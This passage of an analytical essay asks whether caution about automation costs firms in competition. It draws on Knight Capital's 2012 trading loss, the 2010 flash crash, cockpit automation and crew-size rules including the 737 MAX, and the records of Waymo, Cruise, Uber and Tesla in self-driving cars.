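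The figures end before funds could use today's language models, which can read company reports and news as well as analyse prices. But they do show that slow decisions do far more harm in some kinds of trading than in others. A trader in a latency race who is a millisecond late loses the whole profit on that trade, while a manager who expects a currency to fall over the next six months can spend a day thinking and lose almost nothing.

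### Speed without brakes

Knight Capital benefited from automation until 2012. It handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares, and its automatic router could divide a customer's order into smaller ones and send them to different exchanges within moments. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the router malfunctioned while handling 212 small orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million as a result.

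The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the error back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a trading function but left its code in the router. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the part that counted how many shares the router had already bought or sold, and they never tested whether the old function still worked. In July 2012 they wrote new code that reused the signal that had once switched on the old function. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

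When the market opened, the signal made the eighth server run the old function. The server kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it once it had bought or sold enough no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

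Knight's staff were watching, but they couldn't work out what was happening. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails about an error, but it hadn't marked them as warnings and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the huge positions building up soon after trading began. While the router was still running, technicians tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

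An automatic limit would have worked much better than the people did. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where many of them appeared, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. Even a $50 million limit for the whole firm would have stopped the router after about 20 seconds. If the losses had been in proportion, Knight would have lost around $3.5 million.

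Knight needed a $400 million rescue from other financial firms within days, and in 2013 it merged with a rival, GETCO. It lost its independence because of one morning with too few checks, whereas LIFFE survived even though years of caution had led it to lose its largest product.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 had already shown that machines can disrupt a whole market. According to a joint report by the SEC and the American futures regulator, the crash began when prices were already falling and an investment company started to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell even faster.

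In one period of 14 seconds, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold, so they absorbed almost none of the selling. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell almost 1,000 points below its opening level, and most of the final drop took minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Then the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

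Economists still argue about how much of the crash the selling program caused. Prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. Even so, the effect of the five-second pause is hard to explain unless programs were reacting to each other, because the pause was long enough to interrupt them but far too short for a committee to meet.

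### Limits on trading machines

In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that are obviously wrong or that would put a customer or the broker over a preset financial limit. Each broker's chief executive must also certify every year that its controls comply. The rule already existed when Knight's router failed, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty for breaking it in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

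Such a rule can keep brokers from dropping checks on orders to compete on speed. A check takes time, even if only millionths of a second, so a broker that introduces one alone may lose its fastest customers. When every broker has to check, none loses much by doing so. Before 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange with no check, which traders called naked access.

Circuit breakers stop trading after a large price movement. American regulators introduced them for the whole market after the crash of October 1987, and added pauses for individual stocks after the flash crash. A large company's shares generally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls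 7% in a day, except during the last part of the session. This happened four times in March 2020. During these pauses, people can look for errors and decide whether they still want to trade.

A speed bump addresses the races directly. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. In that time the exchange can update certain standing orders to match new prices elsewhere, so a fast trader can't trade against them at the old prices. The SEC approved IEX's design in 2016 but rejected a rival exchange's speed bump in 2020 because that design would have delayed only some traders. Aquilina and colleagues find no broad agreement among regulators about which measures are appropriate.

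Budish and two other economists have proposed a more thorough change, frequent batch auctions. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so any lead, even a millionth of a second, is an advantage. In a batch auction, the exchange would collect the orders that arrive within a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them together at one price. Traders would then compete mainly on price. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that designs that end latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%.

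A tenth of a second is still too short for someone to approve a trade, so these auctions would end the race without restoring human approval. Competition has removed that approval from individual trades wherever tiny delays decide who gets the profit, and no regulator has tried to restore it. But the competitive pressure depends on how an exchange handles orders, which people can change. People have also kept the power to restrict and stop the trading machines, by setting limits in advance that other machines enforce.

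## Did airlines and aircraft makers that kept pilots in charge fall behind?

Boeing lets pilots override the automatic limits on its aircraft and Airbus does not, yet for about fifteen years before 2019 the two companies delivered similar numbers of airliners. Airlines that kept a third person in the cockpit after their rivals stopped paid more for their crews, but not enough to put them out of business. Unlike a trading firm, an airline can't gain an advantage by removing people first, because regulators decide how many pilots an airliner needs and hold its competitors to the same rule.

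### What an autopilot decides

The first autopilots only kept an aircraft level. In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past judges near Paris with his hands in the air while gyroscopes, spinning wheels that resist tilting, worked the controls. Later autopilots could hold a height and direction. In 1965 a British airliner, the Trident, made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers, and by the 1980s computers could follow a whole route the pilots had typed in.

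During an automatic landing, the system follows radio beams from the runway, raises the nose just before touchdown and reduces engine power. The pilots choose the runway, set up the system, watch it and decide whether to abandon the landing. They also decide whether to take off, how to avoid a storm, and where to go if an engine fails. An autopilot therefore makes thousands of small adjustments that nobody approves, while people make the rarer decisions about what it should do. Airbus has tested much more autonomy than airlines use. FLYER describes an A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while two pilots' hands hovered over the controls.

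The Trident was the first airliner with automatic landing, which helped British European Airways land in London's fog. But its makers built only 117, while Boeing built more than 1,800 of its similar 727. The Trident was too small for most other airlines, and they did not want automatic landing enough to buy the plane anyway.

### Hard limits and soft limits

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has fly-by-wire controls. The pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore block a pilot's command. In normal operation, they prevent the pilot from banking more than 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 g, a load of two and a half times the aircraft's weight. They also prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, meaning that the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep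 an angle.

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, followed in 1995 with soft limits. Near the edge of safe flight, the controls become harder to move and warnings sound, but the pilot can push past the limits in an emergency, as Airways' *Airbus Flight Laws* explains. Both companies had adopted fly-by-wire by then, but Airbus had given its computers more autonomy.

Some pilots objected to the Airbus approach. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (1999) quotes Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union. He accepted that more than 3.8 g might damage an aircraft, but pointed out that hitting the ground damages it more. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled well over 2.5 g to recover from a dive over the Pacific. The case for hard limits is that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all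 the way back and the computer will make the aircraft climb as steeply as it safely can, while a Boeing pilot has to find that limit by feel.

Accident figures don't settle the argument. Airbus' *Safety Innovation #7* (2023) reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with automatic limits, but Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787 among these aircraft. The figure may therefore show that limits help, but not that hard limits are better than soft ones. The difference between Airbus and Boeing may also be smaller than people think. A reader who seems to be an airline pilot, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* (2013), says that all jets warn or resist the pilot near the limits, and that Airbus has slightly more of these systems and sets them to act slightly earlier.

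The companies' own figures show how their deliveries changed:

| Year | Airbus deliveries | Boeing deliveries | Airbus's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 61 | 290 | 17% |
| 2003 | 305 | 281 | 52% |
| 2018 | 800 | 806 | 50% |
| 2019 | 863 | 380 | 69% |
| 2024 | 766 | 348 | 69% |

Airbus caught up with Boeing in the fifteen years after the A320 appeared, and fly-by-wire probably helped. It let Airbus make its larger aircraft handle like the A320, which saved airlines money on retraining pilots. But Airbus could have gained the same advantage from fly-by-wire with soft limits, which pilots can override.

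Other comparisons also suggest that the extra autonomy mattered little to customers. The Boeing 737, the A320's main competitor, still moved its main control surfaces without fly-by-wire, yet Boeing had half of all deliveries in 2018. Among large long-distance jets, the 777 had softer limits than the Airbus A340 but outsold it by more than four to one, largely because the A340 had four engines and burned more fuel. Airbus's jump in 2019 came from the grounding of the 737 MAX after two crashes. Sales figures can't rule out a small effect of hard limits, but fuel, price and training costs explain the large changes much better.

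### When the computer hands back control

Air France flight 447 showed what can happen when automation shuts off in flight. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot switched off and the computers stopped enforcing the limit that prevents a stall. The captain was on a rest break, and one of the two copilots pulled the nose up and mostly kept pulling.

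The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people on board died.

The handover problem is that pilots get less practice as automation improves, and the situations they still have to handle are the ones too difficult for the computer. If an autopilot switched off unexpectedly once in 10,000 flying hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would face this about once every twelve years, perhaps at night and in a storm.

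Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. Their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but without the automation the pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. Drivers who rely on car autopilots and people who supervise AI agents could lose skills in a similar way.

Fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply since the 1960s, partly because of automation, so none of this means that airlines would be safer without autopilots. But a cockpit with more autonomy still needs people who can take over, and an airline must still spend some money to keep them in practice.

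### The third person in the cockpit

American regulators set the size of airline crews long before modern automation. In 1930, when they proposed requiring a copilot on three-engined airliners, an executive complained that his flights carried only about seven passengers and that so many crew members would be "an economic absurdity". The regulators withdrew the plan but imposed a similar rule on larger aircraft a year later, according to a 1981 history in *World*, the staff magazine of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). From 1948, airliners above 80,000 pounds also needed a flight engineer, who typically looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems.

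By the mid-1960s, automation and simpler instrument panels had eliminated much of the flight engineer's work. The FAA dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began to decide how many crew members each new type needed based on their workload. It approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but ALPA, the pilots' union, pressed airlines to carry a third. The union argued that a third person could spot other aircraft and take over if a pilot fell ill, but it was also protecting jobs.

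By one estimate, the third person cost up to $200,000 a year for each jet, because an aircraft needs several crews. A jet that makes eight flights a day with 90 passengers on each carries about 260,000 people a year, so the third person would add less than a dollar per passenger. An airline with 50 such jets would still save up to $10 million a year by removing the third person. Piedmont Airlines offered its pilots higher pay and shorter hours in return for two-person crews, while the Alaskan airline Wien endured a 21-month strike.

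The dispute escalated in 1980, when the FAA approved a new jet, the DC-9-80, for two pilots. ALPA threatened a walkout. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that the union called it off after the government agreed to appoint a task force. The three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. They held ten days of hearings, watched crews at work on dozens of flights and compared the safety records.

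In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) unanimously concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third person. They thought the same might be true of the upcoming Boeing 757, Boeing 767 and Airbus A310. In 1980, two-person crews flew 42% of American scheduled passenger departures, and none of the more than four million flights that year ended in a fatal accident.

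That record was good, but it could not prove that two-person crews were as safe as three-person crews. Having no fatal accidents in about 1.7 million flights with two-person crews is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 1.8 per million flights. The task force looked at more years than these flights cover. Advocates of larger crews mostly argued that a third person added a margin of safety, not that two pilots were unsafe. Such a margin is very hard to detect when accidents are so rare.

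United Airlines had flown its 737s with three pilots since 1968. Its pilots agreed to crews of two in August 1981, weeks after the task force reported, and a union official admitted that the extra pilot had put the airline at a competitive disadvantage. United had paid for a third pilot for 13 years and is still one of the world's largest airlines. Eastern Air Lines had agreed under union pressure to fly the 757 with a crew of three, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, but the aircraft entered service with two.

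The Australian airline Ansett was the only one to carry flight engineers on the 767, at a cost that FlightGlobal puts at A$3.5 million a year. It did so from 1983 to 1998, according to TravelUpdate's *Why did Boeing make Ansett a special version of the 767*. Ansett then had to convert the cockpits and retrain its crews.

Ansett's flight engineers are unlikely to have caused its collapse in September 2001. The airline was reportedly losing about A$1.3 million a day by then, so employing them for a year would have cost less than three days of losses, and Ansett had stopped paying for the extra crew three years earlier. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated why Ansett had to ground its 767s shortly before the collapse and found "deeper system and resource weaknesses" in the airline group (ATSB (2002)).

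Competition helped remove the third person from the cockpit, since United's pilots could see that their airline's higher costs threatened their jobs. The late adopters copied their rivals when the cost began to worry them, and they could do so quickly because Boeing had designed the aircraft for two pilots from the start.

### From two pilots to one

Aircraft makers and some airlines have since considered removing the second pilot, at least for part of the flight. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, only one would be on duty for the whole flight. In *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe*, ALPA blames foreign manufacturers for pushing the idea. Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on a single-pilot cruise for the A350. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency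 (EASA) studied whether it could allow either arrangement, citing the industry's needs and possible gains in safety and efficiency.

EASA hired Dutch and German aerospace research centres to assess the risks of leaving one pilot at the controls, and Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) presented the results. The agency concluded in June 2025 that a level of safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The remaining pilot might fall asleep or become ill, and nobody would be there to catch mistakes. Air France 447 still had two pilots in the cockpit during the captain's break, when a reduced crew would have had only one.

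EASA found that nobody had yet proved it safe to fly with fewer pilots, though better technology could change that. Before it reconsiders, it wants cockpits that can manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic safety backups (AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*). It has redirected part of its rule-making to these "smart cockpits". ALPA warns in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure to reduce crews has not ended, while the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, doubts that anyone could ever reduce the risks of flying with one pilot to a tolerable level. Both organisations represent pilots, whose jobs are at stake, but EASA reached its conclusion using evidence from its own contractors.

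By late 2026, large airliners still needed two pilots, and EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In the United States, the FAA reversed an earlier step towards smaller crews that September. It ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets, affecting roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later, the head of the FAA supported looking for another way to let single pilots fly these jets (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

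### Why caution costs so little

A manufacturer can't put a new airliner into service until a regulator issues a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets safety standards and specifies the minimum crew. The manufacturer must show that this crew can handle the workload. Foreign aircraft need approval too, so Airbus could not sell American airlines an A310 that flew with fewer pilots than the FAA would accept.

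The requirement to fly with two pilots applies to every airline, just as every American broker must carry out order checks. Even if the second pilot accounts for 3% of an airline's costs, no rival may save that money by flying with one, so an airline doesn't have to give up market share to keep two pilots for safety.

But certification protects a cautious company from being undercut only while the rules require the same caution of its competitors. Once the FAA had approved the 737 for two pilots, United had to pay for a third while its competitors did not. If EASA one day approves a single pilot for the cruise, airlines that keep two awake will face the same problem. Passengers might prefer those airlines, since ALPA cites a poll in which 80% of people wanted two pilots working together, but it is less clear whether they would pay more for a ticket.

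Regulators can also shift authority to machines at every airline at once. Since the 1990s, the United States has required large airliners to carry a system that detects other aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, because one crew followed its system's instruction while the other followed an air traffic controller's contradictory instruction. The United Nations' civil aviation agency then clarified that pilots should follow the system, and no airline gained an advantage from the change.

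### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best evidence from aviation that competition can lead a company to give a machine too much control. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines meant to make it up to 15% more fuel-efficient. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737 and that a completely new aircraft was probably the right answer.

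Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeings for more than a decade, told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August 2011 Boeing had decided to adapt the 737 after all. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites an analyst's estimate that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion.

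The new engines were larger, and their position tended to push the nose up in some extreme manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS acted wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic".

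Boeing also had a strong reason not to draw attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. That discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, the company asked the FAA for permission to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know that MCAS had been made more powerful.

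In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft while the pilots tried to raise them. The crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people. Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX, and in January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion, over twice the $7 billion it might have saved by not designing a new aircraft. But a new design would have arrived years later, and Airbus would have won more orders in the meantime.

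Competitive pressure made Boeing less careful, much as Hendrycks would predict. But airlines wanted lower fuel bills and less retraining, not an aircraft that could overrule its pilots. Giving MCAS that power won Boeing no customers. The company did it because it was a cheap way to fix a handling problem.

The FAA should have stopped this during certification, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some of these employees had raised concerns about MCAS, but their colleagues had dismissed those concerns. Before the MAX could fly passengers again in the United States, in late 2020, Boeing had to make MCAS compare two sensors, act only once each time the nose rose too far, and never push the nose down so hard that the pilots couldn't pull it back up. The FAA also required the simulator training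 that Boeing had tried to avoid.

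## Did the cautious self-driving car companies lose?

Waymo, the most cautious of the well-known American self-driving companies, was far ahead of the others by late 2026. Two faster programmes ended after their cars harmed pedestrians. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Tesla released its software to customers early and has faced few consequences for doing so, but its driverless service is still small.

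Narayanan and Kapoor use this industry to argue that careful companies can win. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that safer companies have done better in the market, and they think the link is causal. In their view, Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence, and poor safety also contributed to Uber's failure. They give regulators some of the credit, because the rules were light but every company knew it could lose its permit. They leave open how much Tesla's approach will hurt it.

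### Waymo's slow rollout

Waymo began in 2009 as a project at Google and still belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research group that American insurers fund.) In 2020 Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. By 2024 they were driving 20.9 million miles a year there.

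Waymo grew large despite its slow start. Its driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by June 2026, more than four-fifths of them in the previous 18 months. It served 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In one week in October, it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's figures for September show it giving about 357,000 rides a week there, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

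Waymo still opens each city in stages. In Dallas, it began in February 2026 by accepting only people from a waiting list, and it carried nearly 150,000 of them before opening bookings to everyone in August. Even then, it had not begun driverless testing on the city's freeways (Waymo's *From the road* (2026)).

### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even very small incidents with driverless cars, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to correct for this difference. They read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, and compared them with human drivers' police-reported crashes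 in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure comes from very few miles. Waymo also drove on easier roads, which is a larger problem. Nearly half of its crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a careful driver.

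Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, partly because many of its cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes involving driverless cars from all American operators with crashes involving human-driven cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

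Waymo reports more favourable figures up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58. It estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% below the human rate on its own figures and about 76% below it on theirs.

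Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on what people tell the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo helped produce that comparison, but its results are in the same direction as the independent study's.

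### How Cruise lost its permit

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was expanding faster and had started or announced services in several other cities. Within days of the California decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's motor vehicle department then asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet.

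On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, in part by not showing officials the video of the dragging at first. Cruise disputed the claim about the video. It stopped driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November.

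In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on them. It cited growing competition and the time and money the business would still need. Waymo kept its permit throughout and continued to expand in the same city.

Cruise never published enough mileage data for a proper crash rate, so its rate can only be estimated roughly. In autumn 2023, it said its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. Teoh and colleagues count 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, or about 8 per million miles. That is five times Waymo's rate in San Francisco, where Cruise did most of its driving. Even if Cruise had driven twice as far as it said, its rate would have been more than double Waymo's.

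### Uber's tests and what came after

Uber's test cars had an operator behind the wheel. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her, so it didn't predict her path. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator was looking at her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

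Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and Uber never resumed them there. It restarted testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December, and two years later it transferred its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora. As part of the deal, Uber invested $400 million in Aurora and received shares. Safety problems had damaged the programme, but money was also a factor. Uber lost $8.5 billion in 2019, and the pandemic then cut demand for its rides.

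Uber has since become a late adopter that offers other companies' driverless cars through its app. Passengers in Austin and Atlanta can use it to book Waymo's cars. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 300 Waymo cars in Austin and more than 200 in Atlanta, out of at least 3,600 nationwide. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, before these services began. It arranges more than 30 million trips a day worldwide, so a few hundred robotaxis can hardly have affected its profits so far.

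Uber's position shows that a company can survive without its own self-driving technology as long as it has something the leader wants, in this case a large number of customers. But Waymo takes bookings directly in most of its cities and competes with Uber there. If passengers get used to Waymo's app, Uber may have less to offer Waymo.

### Tesla's early release

Tesla introduced Autopilot, which steers and controls speed on highways, in 2015. It later gave customers a more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, and in late 2022 made it available to everyone in North America who had bought it. Despite the name, the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

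In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars to make Autopilot warn inattentive drivers more strongly. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a young woman. Two months later, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after reports that cars using it had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

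More crashes followed in 2026. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes deaths in which Tesla's software was reportedly on, though heavy redactions in the federal records make its role hard to determine. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in the first nine months of the year in which airbags deployed while driver assistance was on, well over twice as many as a year earlier. Customers also drove more miles with the software, but Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster. Tesla says that cars using Full Self-Driving have far fewer major collisions than human drivers, but even if that is right, the figure measures the software together with a person who can correct it.

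Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an observer in the front seat (Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025)). By late July 2026, Tesla's cars had driven about 380,000 miles without a supervisor inside, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American site Electrek. That is too few miles to judge the service's safety, because human drivers, at 4.06 crashes per million miles, would average about 1.5 crashes over that distance and would have none about one time in five.

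On 3 September 2026 Tesla started carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October NHTSA began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, speed in school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The Cybercabs had eight crashes in about their first two months, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from this without the cars' mileage.

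Waymo has had failures as well. Federal investigators are examining a crash in which one of its cars hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The company also stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026.

### Carmakers that gave up

Some carmakers dropped their driverless programmes without having had a famous crash. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint company, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive said profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off, and the company shifted its work to driver assistance. BMW and Mercedes-Benz had suspended their joint work on automated driving in 2020. After closing Cruise's robotaxi business, GM announced it would sell a car in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road on highways.

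None of these companies has gone out of business for lack of robotaxis, but this is weak evidence that waiting is safe. Americans buy around 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, and Waymo's fleet is a few thousand. Robotaxis would threaten Ford only if many people used them instead of owning a car. Waymo also buys its vehicles from carmakers such as Jaguar, so a company without driverless software can still sell to one that has it.

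### Did safety decide who won?

Cruise is the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The same regulator gave Cruise and Waymo the same permission in the same city on the same day. Cruise seems to have crashed much more often than Waymo, and it lost its permit three weeks after a terrible crash. But the regulator also punished Cruise for what it had failed to disclose. If Cruise had been more candid, it might have returned to the road sooner with the same cars.

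Another explanation is that having a rich parent company may produce both caution and success. A parent that can bear heavy losses lets a company wait until its cars are ready, and keeps it alive while rivals close. Argo AI's closure shows that cost alone can end a programme. In 2023 Cruise lost about $2.7 billion, equal to more than a quarter of GM's profit. Alphabet's Other Bets, the division that includes Waymo, lost about $4.1 billion, but that was less than 6% of Alphabet's profit. The division was still losing heavily in the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

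Waymo's engineers may also have built a better system. That would make its cars safer and its service easier to expand, even if its managers had been no more careful than Cruise's. And with only four companies, the safest would come first a quarter of the time even if safety had no effect on success.

Tesla is the strongest case against the argument. It ended 2025 worth well over $1 trillion, many times Waymo's valuation, and the Florida verdict was a tiny fraction of that. When crashes cost a company so little, the market does little to discourage it from risking other people's safety. But Tesla's value does not show that its approach to robotaxis succeeded, because investors also value its car business and future prospects. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year, but seven years later Tesla had about 1,000.

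I would claim only that a serious crash can stop a driverless programme when a regulator can withdraw its permit and its owner is already impatient.

For better evidence, researchers would have to show that cautious rollouts lead to fewer serious crashes at companies with similar technology and funding, and that serious crashes make companies lose business. They could test the second claim by comparing companies that made similar driving errors when only one of them hurt somebody. Whether an error injures someone often depends on who happens to be nearby, so a difference in the companies' later growth would probably be due to the crash. This research would need many more companies, including Chinese ones, and public mileage data from all of them. Teoh and colleagues want American regulators to require companies to publish their mileage.

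Austin may provide a smaller test, since Waymo and Tesla both carry passengers there. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument will look stronger if Tesla crashes more often and loses riders or permission to operate, but weaker if it crashes more often and still takes Waymo's customers by charging less.

### A cautious rollout can end without a driver

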